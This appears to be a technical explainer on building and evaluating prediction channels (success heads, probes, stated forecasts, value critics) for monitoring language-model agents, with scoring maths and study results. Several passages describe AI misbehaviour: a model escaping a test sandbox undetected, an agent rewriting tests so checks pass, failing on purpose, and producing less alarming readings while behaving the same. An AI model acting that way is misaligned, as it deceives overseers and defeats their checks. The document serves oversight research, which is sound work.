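# Adding self-prediction and outcome-prediction channels to language-model agents for monitoring

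## Agents, prediction heads and what a monitor wants from them

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and receives the results as text. A prediction channel is an extra output of the agent that forecasts something an overseer can check later: whether the task will succeed, what the agent will do in the next few steps, or how it usually behaves in a certain kind of situation. Some channels are small numerical layers attached to the model's internal states, and others are sentences that the agent writes. Developers first built these channels for training, because a learning system improves faster if it can estimate how well it will do. Estimates used to monitor an agent have to meet different requirements.

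### The agent loop

A run is one complete attempt at a task. It starts with a request. The model picks an action, the environment returns an observation (the output of a command, say, or the contents of a file), and both go onto the end of a growing history, which the model reads before it picks again. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools, writes a whole run as

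$$\tau = (q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T, y)$$

where $q$ is the request, each $a_t$ an action, each $o_t$ the observation that came back, and $y$ the outcome label: 1 if the run solved the task and 0 if it did not.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing its next action given everything it has seen so far. In a language-model agent, the policy is the network itself. An action is a string of tokens, the word pieces the model reads and writes, and the action's probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in turn.

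Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial. The developer lets the agent attempt many tasks, scores the runs, and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ so that actions from the better runs become more likely. In the simplest version, each run moves the weights in proportion to

$$(y - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $h_t$ the history at step $t$, and $b$ a baseline, typically the success rate to be expected. If $b$ is 0.6, a success pushes up every action in the run with weight 0.4, and a failure pushes every action down with weight 0.6. The trouble is that all the actions share one label, which arrives at the very end. A run that succeeded in spite of a blunder at step 12 makes the blunder more likely too.

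The usual remedy is to estimate at every step how well things stand, and to credit an action with the change in the estimate. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, train two such estimates side by side. One covers the reward still to come. The other is the probability of eventual success,

$$p^{\pi}(h_t) = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(y = 1 \mid h_t).$$

The $\pi$ specifies the policy, so the quantity is the chance that this particular policy completes the task from this particular history. When training changes the policy, the correct value changes too, even if the history is identical.

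### Heads, probes, separate predictors and stated forecasts

For each token it reads, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The model's ordinary output layer multiplies this list by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers for Llama 3, an open model from Meta. A matrix of that shape has about 525 million entries.

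A prediction head takes the same hidden state and outputs a prediction instead of the next token. It can be tiny. In *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the head that scores the current state is one linear layer,

$$V(s) = W_V h + b_V,$$

with a single row of weights. At Llama 3's width that makes 4,097 numbers. A value head is a head trained to estimate the reward the agent will collect from the current point onward. A success head estimates the probability that the task will be completed, so it needs one more operation to squeeze its output between 0 and 1.

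A probe can be arithmetically identical to a head, but researchers fit it to the hidden states of an existing model and usually leave that model unchanged. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes the procedure for one agent. The researchers cut each recorded run after the agent's first, third, fifth or tenth turn and replayed it through the model. They saved the hidden state of the last token at four depths and fitted a logistic regression to predict the outcome from those 2,048 numbers. They kept all runs of a task together in either the training or the test data, so the probe could not score well by memorising tasks.

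A head trained along with the agent can change the model it is attached to. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes such a system, a robot policy that won the online round of a garment-folding competition. Its success head shares a network with the layers that choose the robot's movements, and the head's training signal also updates that network, at a twentieth of the weight of the movement signal. A developer can prevent this with a stop-gradient, which lets the head learn from the hidden states without changing them. Many training systems instead put the value head on a separate copy of the model, called the critic. The critic reads the same history as the agent but has its own hidden states, so a monitor cannot use it to look inside the network that is acting.

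Heads and probes require access to the model's internals, but a separate predictor model needs only the text of the run, so it can be used with commercial models whose weights are secret. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) built such predictors for coding agents. Some were simple word-count classifiers and others were small fine-tuned language models.

To get a stated forecast, the overseer asks the agent to write a probability, which requires no new components. But the policy chooses the forecast one token at a time through the ordinary output layer, just as it chooses actions. The question also becomes part of the history and may influence what the agent does next, unless the overseer asks it in a copy of the run and then discards the copy.

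### One run, five channels

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a date-handling library in which one test fails. The agent runs the test (step 1), searches the code, and makes a first edit, but the test still fails (step 10). By step 30 a second edit has made the test pass. The agent tidies up and submits at step 40. The developer's checker then runs the full test suite and finds two tests that used to pass but now fail, so the outcome label is 0.

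This is a plausible length. *SWE-Residual* (2026) is a benchmark built from attempts that agents submitted as complete but that failed the checker. The median attempt took 24 steps on one source of tasks and 134 on another. The near miss is also realistic, since the median failed attempt on the longer tasks passed 98.4% of the checker's tests.

The table gives invented but consistent readings. The reward is 1 for success, minus 0.005 for every step taken.

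| Channel | What it predicts | After step 1 | After step 10 | After step 30 | When the truth is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value head | Reward still to come | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Step 40 |
| Success head | Chance that the task succeeds | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.85 | Step 40 |
| Stated forecast | The same, in the agent's words | "90%" | "75%" | "95%" | Step 40 |
| Probe for an upcoming action | Chance that the agent edits the test file within ten steps | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.04 | Steps 11, 20 and 40 |
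| Self-prediction of a general habit | Share of such tasks in which the agent would edit the test file | "2 in 100" | "2 in 100" | "2 in 100" | After many more runs |

The value head and the success head differ only by the expected penalty for the remaining steps. After step 10, about 30 steps remain, with a total penalty of 0.15. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, with no discount for delay, the two heads have the same target.

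Both readings drop after the failed first edit, but a good forecaster should not lower them too far. *SkillFlow* (2026) compares four attempts to fix one real bug. In one of the two successful runs, the agent also began with a faulty edit, then inspected it and redid it. In the two failed runs, the agent never made a successful edit and kept searching and viewing files. A broken edit at step 10 is therefore weak evidence that the run will fail, and is perhaps a better sign than no edit at all.

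Forecasts of success and reward can't be checked until the run ends and somebody scores it. Each run yields one label, however many forecasts the head made along the way, and one label is weak evidence about the head's accuracy. The success head gave 0.85 after step 30 and the run failed, but even with a well-calibrated head, runs given 0.85 should fail about 15 times in 100. Only a long record can show whether the head is unreliable or the failure was chance. If the overseer stops the run at step 10 because the forecast looks poor, nobody finds out how it would have ended.

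Predictions of the agent's own later actions can be checked much sooner. For example, we know at step 20 whether the agent edited the test file between steps 11 and 20. A 40-step run contains 31 such ten-step windows, but they overlap, so they provide fewer than 31 independent checks. There is some reason to expect hidden states to hold this kind of information, because *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents carry an internal representation of the program that covers both past changes and future edits.

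Predictions about general behaviour take the longest to check. The agent's "2 in 100" is a claim about a whole class of tasks, so it stays the same across the row, and no single run can confirm or refute it. Even 100 fresh runs would give only weak evidence, because if the true rate is 2%, the chance of seeing no instance in 100 runs is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. To check a claim about rare behaviour, an overseer has to run the agent hundreds of times or construct situations designed to elicit the behaviour.

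### Why an overseer would want such outputs

The most obvious reason is that agents produce more output than people can read. By late 2026, each OpenAI researcher was directing nearly six eight-hour workdays' worth of agent work a day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. Inc. Russia took these figures from a letter that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sent to the prime minister. They rest partly on OpenAI's own estimates, but the conclusion doesn't require them to be exact.

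Developers already use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The monitor is commonly another language model that reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. This kind of monitoring is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties monitors depend on are fading faster than the team had anticipated.

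*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model in the test could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Models can now solve a growing range of hard problems without written reasoning. Monitors that see only actions have also become less effective. The article also reports that when AISI told models to break out of its weakest simulated sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, against less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure measures how much such a monitor can miss, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the model refused in 64% of all test episodes and AISI was testing a pre-release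 version with its safeguards off.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places where an overseer can look: internal activations, written reasoning, external actions, and messages between agents. Heads and probes use the activations, so they do not depend on the agent writing down its reasoning. AISI warns that activation-based methods could also degrade.

Unlike most monitoring output, a forecast can be checked against what happens. When a monitor flags a plan as suspicious, somebody has to investigate to learn whether the flag was right, and often nobody does. A success head's forecast of 0.45 can be scored automatically against the result of a test suite. An overseer can therefore measure the channel's accuracy over thousands of runs without reading any of them, then use the forecasts to choose which twenty of last night's five hundred runs to review. Larchenko's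 robot system does something similar during data collection. Once the smoothed success estimate has exceeded 0.25, the system saves the simulation state if the estimate falls more than 0.12 below its peak, because the drop probably marks the moment when the policy ruined a promising fold.

However, a success forecast predicts only the checker's verdict, not how the agent obtained it. If the coding agent rewrote the failing test so that it always passed, and the checker used the rewritten file, a jump to 0.99 in the success head's forecast would be correct. This is the reason to include the fourth row of the table as well as the second.

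### Two questions for any channel

A forecast can look accurate merely because some tasks are hard and some models are weak, even if it carries no information about the particular run. Shi and Assunção tested for this on 3,492 coding runs by seven models, using predictors that read the run's text after 10, 20 or 40 steps. At step 20, their main predictors reached an AUROC of about 0.62, meaning that a randomly chosen success got a better forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 62% of the time. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same task reached 0.92. The predictors added nothing measurable beyond the task's difficulty and which model was running. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for long research tasks, where an agent's uncertainty midway was a poor guide to failure, partly because an unsure agent may still change direction and recover.

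In principle, a prediction channel has something to detect. In a separate data set where two older models attempted each task at least four times, Shi and Assunção attribute 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs of the same model on the same task. Some of that variation must come from choices the agent has not yet made at step 10, which no channel could predict. Their predictors used only text, so the results don't show how much of the rest is reflected in hidden states.

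The other question is whether the channel stays informative as the agent is trained. Every update to the policy also updates the forecasts it writes, and a prediction head that shares the policy's weights changes with them. If a developer penalises the agent for alarming readings, the agent can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by behaving the same way while producing less alarming readings.

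## Checking forecasts against what happened

To test a prediction channel, an overseer compares forecasts $f$ with outcome labels $y$ across many runs. Researchers commonly summarise these comparisons with the Brier score, the logarithmic score, calibration error and AUROC.

### Four scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, $(f-y)^2$, averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. The coding agent's success head gave 0.85 after step 30 and the run failed, so that forecast scored $0.85^2 = 0.72$. If the run had succeeded, the same forecast would have scored 0.02.

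Under the logarithmic score, a forecast $f$ of success gets a penalty of $-\ln f$ if the run succeeds and $-\ln(1-f)$ if it fails. On a failed run, the penalty is 1.9 for a forecast of 0.85, 4.6 for a forecast of 0.99, and infinite for a forecast of exactly 1. This makes it the stricter score for confident mistakes, although a handful of them can dominate the average.

Calibration error compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. The overseer sorts the $n$ forecasts into bins, usually ten of equal width, and computes

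$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar f_b - \bar y_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$, $\bar f_b$ their average, and $\bar y_b$ the share of those runs that succeeded. If runs with forecasts around 0.85 succeed 70% of the time, that bin's gap is 0.15.

AUROC is the share of success–failure pairs in which the success received the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving well-calibrated forecasts would make them too low but leave AUROC unchanged.

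Correcting the scale of an agent's forecasts can greatly improve their score while barely changing their order. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) analysed the confidences an agent stated during 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. Most were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. The researchers then fitted a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates. AUROC, which measures order, moved by only 0.01, while the logarithmic score improved by 5.67. The correction fixed the scale, but the corrected forecasts beat a constant forecast, set at the agent's average success rate, by just 0.008, so they contained very little information about which runs would succeed.

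### Why the true probability gets the best Brier score

Let $p$ be the agent's true probability of success from the current point, and assume that the forecast has no effect on it. With probability $p$ the forecaster pays $(1-f)^2$, and otherwise $f^2$, so the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = f^2 - 2pf + p = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $f$, and the squared term is zero when $f = p$ and positive otherwise, so the expected Brier score is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. If $p$ is 0.6, the expected score is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.33 for a forecast of 0.9.

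Scoring rules with this property are called proper. The logarithmic score is proper too, but the plain absolute difference $|f-y|$ is not. Its expected value is $p + (1-2p)f$, which for $p = 0.6$ is lowest at $f = 1$, so a forecaster who believes 60% would get the best expected score by stating 100%.

The proof fails if the forecaster can influence the outcome. For example, an agent could forecast whether it will succeed and then fail on purpose.

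An agent may forecast at every step of a run. Raghu and colleagues prove that if the overseer scores each forecast against the final label and adds the scores with fixed positive weights, the agent gets the best expected total only by reporting the true probability at every step. Scoring the average of the forecasts instead can reward exaggeration. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 at step 1 and 0.9 at step 2. Truthful forecasts average 0.7, for an expected Brier score of 0.13. Reporting 1.0 at step 2 raises the average to 0.75 and improves the expected score to 0.11.

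### A good score with no information about the run

Suppose an agent solves an easy task in nine of ten runs and a hard task in one of ten. A forecaster who never looks at the runs always predicts a 0.9 chance of success on the easy task and 0.1 on the hard one.

The calibration error is 0, because exactly 90% of the runs with a forecast of 0.9 succeed and exactly 10% of the others do. Eighteen forecasts miss by 0.1 and two miss by 0.9, so the Brier score is $(18 \times 0.01 + 2 \times 0.81)/20 = 0.09$. The logarithmic score is 0.33, against 0.69 for always answering 0.5. For AUROC there are ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs:

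| Successful run | Failed run | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 81 | Correct order | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 | Wrong order | 0 |

The total is 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC (computed over all pairs) is 0.90. Within-task AUROC uses only the 18 pairs in the middle rows, which are all ties, so it is 0.5. An overseer using these forecasts to find the one bad run among the ten easy ones would do no better than picking at random.

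These success counts come from *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, in which one agent attempted two repair tasks in Django, a web framework, ten times each.

In general,

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $w$ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same task and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC over the remaining pairs. Here $w$ is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as a benchmark adds tasks. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, draws attention to the common design with one run per task. In that case $w$ is exactly 0, and no pooled AUROC, however high, can show that a predictor knows anything about the attempt beyond the difficulty of the task.

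### Three confounds and how to remove them

**Base rate.** If an agent nearly always fails, a constant low forecast of success gets a very good Brier score. By the proof above, always forecasting the base rate $p$ scores $p(1-p)$. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to state its confidence at each step, and its Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the training reward. But only 4.6% to 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful runs, and constant forecasts at those rates would also score between 0.044 and 0.054. Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning the base rate. Evaluations should therefore report the constant forecast's score next to the channel's.

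Forecasts can score well just by tracking task difficulty. Within-task AUROC removes this confound if each task has several runs. If each task has only one, the overseer can build a second predictor that sees the task description but not the run, and measure how much adding the channel improves its predictions. Bulut found that on 192,315 mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a score based only on whether other attempts at the same problem had succeeded reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 published for probes of hidden states. Bulut also reconstructed one such probe, which reads the model's state after four tokens of its solution. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, about chance level.

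The acting model also has to stay fixed. Shi and Assunção compared runs of the same coding task by different models. Knowing the model's identity alone gave an AUROC of 0.72, while their predictors, which read the run, got 0.60 to 0.61.

Estimating difficulty from a task's other runs gives failed attempts higher forecasts than successful ones. In the easy task above, the other nine runs include eight successes for a successful attempt and nine for the failed attempt, so the within-task AUROC is 0. Bulut recommends treating 0.5 as the neutral value. The result also depends on how an evaluator combines tasks. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) gives every same-task pair equal weight, so a task with two successes and three failures contributes six pairs. Hathidara computes one AUROC per task and averages them, which gives tasks with lopsided results more influence.

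The number of steps taken can make forecasts look more accurate than they are, because failed runs often continue until they hit a step limit, so late steps belong mostly to failures. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Hathidara ranked steps only by how early they came and got an AUROC of 0.817 against the eventual outcome, compared with 0.740 for the untrained agent's stated confidence. Within the first three steps, the same ranking got 0.499, about chance. Comparing runs of the same task at the same step number removes this confound.

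Evaluators can also reintroduce the confound by accident if they test a monitor "25% of the way through" each run, because that point depends on the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* measured the effect on Automata, a published monitor that summarises a run as a sequence of abstract states. Automata's AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn where it had seen about the same amount of the run. Final run length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

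### How much of the monitors' accuracy survives

The same study, from October 2026, examines how much of the accuracy of agent monitors comes from recognising hard tasks. It uses recorded runs in which a model attempted the same task several times. The data consist of 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, 67,074 by Qwen3-Coder-480B, 6,834 runs by 17 models across ten domains, and 10,000 runs by two smaller open models whose hidden states the researchers could recompute.

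They trained predictors on features such as message lengths, error words and repeated actions, splitting the data by task as they did for the probes. They then computed pooled and within-task AUROC from the same forecasts, holding the acting model fixed for the within-task version. They also rebuilt Automata, checked that it matched the published accuracy, and tested the released version of another monitor, EarlyEval.

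| Predictor | Time of forecast | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task, without seeing the run | Before the start | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Behaviour features, Llama 3 runs | After 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Behaviour features, Llama 3 runs | After 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Behaviour features, Qwen3-Coder runs | After 2 to 20 turns | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
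| Automata, Llama 3 runs | After 1 turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval, Qwen3-Coder runs | End of run | Up to 0.77 | Below 0.58 |

After five turns of the Llama 3 runs, the pooled AUROC is 0.186 above chance and the within-task AUROC is 0.043 above it, so less than a quarter of the apparent accuracy remains within tasks. After 20 turns, about three fifths remains. For Qwen3-Coder, essentially none remains at any point up to turn 20. This could hardly have been seen in the pooled figures, because same-task pairs made up at most 0.07% of all pairs. If a monitor went from guessing to ranking those pairs perfectly and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003.

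Probes on hidden states did no better early on. Their average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, even though probes could identify the code repository almost perfectly. With only 142 tasks that had both outcomes, the researchers could rule out a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or more for the second model, but they could have missed a weak signal of 0.53.

The analysis also measures what the current run adds when the overseer already has the task's record. On the 17-model data, the failure rate of a model's other runs on the same task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894 and a Brier score of 0.103. Adding features of the complete current run raised AUROC to 0.923 and left the Brier score at 0.103.

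Predictions do seem to improve as a run progresses. Short runs drop out of the later checkpoints, which could distort the trend, but among 63,657 Llama 3 runs that all lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures were harder to predict for stronger models. Across the 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than capability, so this is only an association, but it gives some reason to doubt that results from small agents will carry over to the agents overseers worry about most.

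### Outside predictors that an agent's own channel must beat

A head or a stated forecast is only worth building if it outperforms predictors that need no changes to the agent. The strongest within-task results so far come from Precog-RM, a model that reads recorded runs (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026, *Divergent Paths*). A standard text encoder turns each action and observation into a list of 3,072 numbers, and a small two-layer network condenses the whole run into a single list of 128. The overseer supplies some labelled runs of the same task, and Precog-RM averages the successes into one reference point and the failures into another. The forecast for a new run depends on which point it is closer to.

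Precog-RM was tested on tasks that were not in its training data, with 50 runs per task from each of three models. Given about 33 labelled runs of a task, its average within-task AUROC was 0.93 to 0.95 on Tau2-Bench, 0.87 to 0.92 on a function-calling benchmark, and 0.78 to 0.87 on simulated medical consultations. An ordinary classifier fitted to the averaged text encodings scored 0.77 to 0.93, so a simple method can extract much of the signal. Precog-RM's advantage is largest when labels are scarce. With two successes and two failures per task, it matched the best ordinary classifier given eight of each.

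These figures are far above those in the October study, but Precog-RM had an easier task. It read complete runs and had labelled runs of the same task to compare them with. The October study's predictors had no labelled runs of the test tasks, and they reached 0.656 on complete runs by one of the smaller open models. The benchmarks also differ, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributes to the gap.

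A version of Precog-RM trained on partial runs can give a verdict before a run ends or abstain. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, it gave an early verdict in 45% of Tau2-Bench runs, and 84% of those verdicts were correct. On the medical consultations, its early verdicts were close to chance. After training on runs from two models, Precog-RM reached an AUROC of about 0.84 on runs from a third. On a benchmark absent from its training data, it did no better than an untrained network.

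For one of the three models, the researchers could also test whether the agent's written reasoning helped ordinary classifiers. The classifiers scored 0.910 with actions and observations alone and 0.906 with the reasoning added. These scores are a demanding baseline for a channel whose claimed advantage is privileged access to the agent's thinking.

Other outside predictors use the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compute 48 features from these probabilities, such as how confidence changes between steps and how unstable it is within a step. They then fit a logistic regression on the features to predict success. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the agent's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.523 and an AUROC of 0.593, while the better version of the calibrator had 0.213 and 0.706. On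 Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644.

The second result seems to come more from correcting the scale of the forecasts than from better knowledge of individual runs. The calibrator's Brier score on the exam was 0.090. A constant forecast of 10% would get the same score if the agent answered one question in ten correctly. Zhang and colleagues do not use a constant forecast as a baseline, and they make no same-task comparison.

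Calibration also transferred worst. The researchers trained a calibrator on a multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. The AUROC was 0.645, practically the same as for a calibrator trained on the exam itself, but the calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.504. An overseer could still use such forecasts to rank runs for review, but could not rely on a fixed threshold, such as acting whenever the forecast drops below 0.3.

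In Hathidara's recorded runs, the untrained agent's average uncertainty about its next token, a single number computed from token probabilities, predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three test environments. In ALFWorld, the AUROC was 0.741 for average uncertainty and 0.517 for stated confidence.

### What to report

Before computing any of these scores, the evaluator must decide how to handle runs that have no outcome label. Raghu and colleagues recorded 500 runs in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They set aside 192 that ended in malformed output, and 145 of the remaining 308 hit the step limit before anyone knew the result. These unfinished runs were three times as long as the finished ones, probably because the tasks were harder, yet the agent's stated confidence was almost the same in both groups. Scoring only the finished runs leaves out the cases where a forecast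 would have been most useful. If a monitor stops runs because they are forecast to go poorly, the forecasts affect which labels are missing, and the bias is harder to correct.

A report on a prediction channel should contain at least the following:

- **The sample:** the number of tasks, the runs per task, the number of tasks with both outcomes, the overall success rate, and the number of runs without a label. Repeats matter a great deal. A task with a 90% success rate shows both outcomes in 18% of two-run samples and 65% of ten-run samples.
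- **The time of the forecast,** as a step number counted from the start, with the number of runs still going at that step. In *Last Step Matters*, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the final step, but halfway through the run none of the signals tested exceeded 0.60.
- **The Brier or logarithmic score** beside that of a constant base-rate forecast, together with the calibration error.
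- **Pooled and within-task AUROC,** the latter with the acting model held fixed, plus the share of same-task pairs and an uncertainty interval. Runs of the same task are not independent, so the interval should come from resampling whole tasks.
- **The same scores for rival predictors** at the same step and with the same labelled data: one that sees only the task or its past record, one that sees only the step number, and an outside predictor that reads the run or its token probabilities.

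## Reading the chance of success from a value head

Training methods that use a value head produce a forecast at every step of a run, so a developer who keeps the head after training gets a prediction channel with very little extra work. An overseer could use the level of the forecast to judge how well the run is going overall, and its rises and falls might show which steps helped or hurt. The evidence for the first use is much stronger than for the second.

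### From one outcome to a value at every step

The best-known method with a value head is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) gives PPO's calculations for a model that writes one long answer and receives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. For an agent, the history at step $t$ takes the place of the partial answer.

The critic reads the history $h_t$ and outputs a single number, $V_\phi(h_t)$, where $\phi$ stands for the critic's weights. The target for this number is the return $G_t$, the sum of all rewards from step $t$ to the end of the run. Training minimises the average squared difference,

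$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(V_\phi(h_t) - G_t\bigr)^2.$$

If the only reward is the final outcome $y$, then $G_t = y$ at every step. A failed 40-step run therefore pulls all 40 values towards 0 in training, including those from before the agent made any mistake. Successful runs with similar early histories pull those early values towards 1. If 60% of the runs that pass through a given history succeed, the squared error there is lowest at 0.6, by the same algebra as for the Brier score. But an agent rarely sees the same long history twice, so the head has to generalise from similar ones.

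PPO then turns the values into an advantage for each action, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average choice at that point. It starts from the change in value across one step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(h_{t+1}) - V_\phi(h_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step, $\gamma$ is a discount for delay, and the value after the last step is 0. Generalised advantage estimation adds this change to the later ones, with weights that shrink at every step:

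$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, an action gets credit only for the immediate change. At $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and the advantage is $y - V_\phi(h_t)$.

Suppose the coding agent that failed at step 40 is rewarded only for the final outcome, and its value head gives 0.60 after step 1, 0.45 after step 10 and 0.85 after step 30. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the next actions after those points get advantages of −0.60, −0.45 and −0.85. Training discourages all three, especially the action at step 31, because the estimated chance of success was highest just before it. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantages from step 11 to step 30 add up to +0.40, and the later ones add up to −0.85. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage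 less likely, but stops changing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction, often 20%.

Relative credit depends on changes in value even at $\lambda = 1$, because before the last step

$$\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = V_\phi(h_{t+1}) - V_\phi(h_t).$$

Changes in the chance of success are harder to estimate than the chance itself. Even if every estimate is accurate to within 0.05, the value head can get the direction wrong for any change smaller than 0.10.

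### Why GRPO and RLOO have no value head

Two popular methods, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), do without a critic. Both run the agent several times on the same task and compare the rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_n$:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}, \qquad \hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \operatorname{mean}_{j \neq i}(r_j).$$

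GRPO and RLOO each give every action in a run the same advantage. If the agent succeeds in two of eight runs, GRPO assigns an advantage of 1.73 to each action in the successful runs and −0.58 to each action in the failed runs. RLOO assigns 0.86 and −0.29.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say the shift to these methods happened because accurate value models are difficult and resource-intensive to train. By their count, an iteration of PPO with a critic as large as the agent takes 1.8 times as much computation as an iteration of GRPO. The critic also needs memory for its own weights and training state.

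As a result, an agent trained with GRPO or RLOO comes without a value head. To add one, an overseer freezes the agent, records many runs with their outcomes, and fits a critic with the squared-error loss above. The head estimates the chance of success for one policy, so the overseer has to refit or at least recheck it whenever the developer updates the agent.

GRPO's group averages cannot replace a value head because they are available only after several complete runs and give one number per task, with no information about the current attempt.

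### The final value as a confidence score

A study from the technology company ByteDance compares a critic's value with other measures of confidence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a model that answers only if its chance of being right exceeds a threshold $t$ set by the user. One scoring rule with this effect gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining, and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

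$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems and tried three approaches. The first put a random threshold in each prompt and applied the scoring rule directly. This failed because the model's refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and the model declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. The second trained the model to state its confidence, and the overseer applied the threshold afterwards. The third used ordinary PPO and took the critic's value at the last token of the answer as the confidence.

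The results were tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The last column below gives the Brier score from always predicting a chance of success equal to the model's own accuracy.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's final value | 0.881 | 0.061 | 0.141 | 0.237 |
| Written, after training on a Brier-type reward | 0.902 | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.239 |
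| Written, after ordinary PPO | 0.786 | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.231 |
| Written, GPT-5 | 0.706 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.218 |

The critic's value was the best calibrated and had the lowest Brier score, although nobody had trained it for this purpose. On two easier sets of competition problems, its AUROC was 0.909 and 0.938, slightly below the 0.955 and 0.951 of the trained written confidence. These figures pool different problems, so some of the accuracy must come from recognising hard ones, and Wu and colleagues do not report within-task AUROC. Because the value comes after the answer is complete, it can help an overseer decide whether to accept a result but cannot help them stop a failing attempt early.

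The calibration of the values did not transfer to another subject, and the calibrator of Zhang and colleagues has the same weakness. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the same model answered only 3.1% correctly. The critic's AUROC was still 0.734, but its calibration error was 0.665, which implies an average value of roughly 0.7. Its Brier score was 0.525, far worse than the 0.030 that a constant forecast of 3.1% would get. An overseer who moves an agent to a new kind of task should therefore recalibrate the head on fresh outcomes.

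### Larger heads, and critics that reason first

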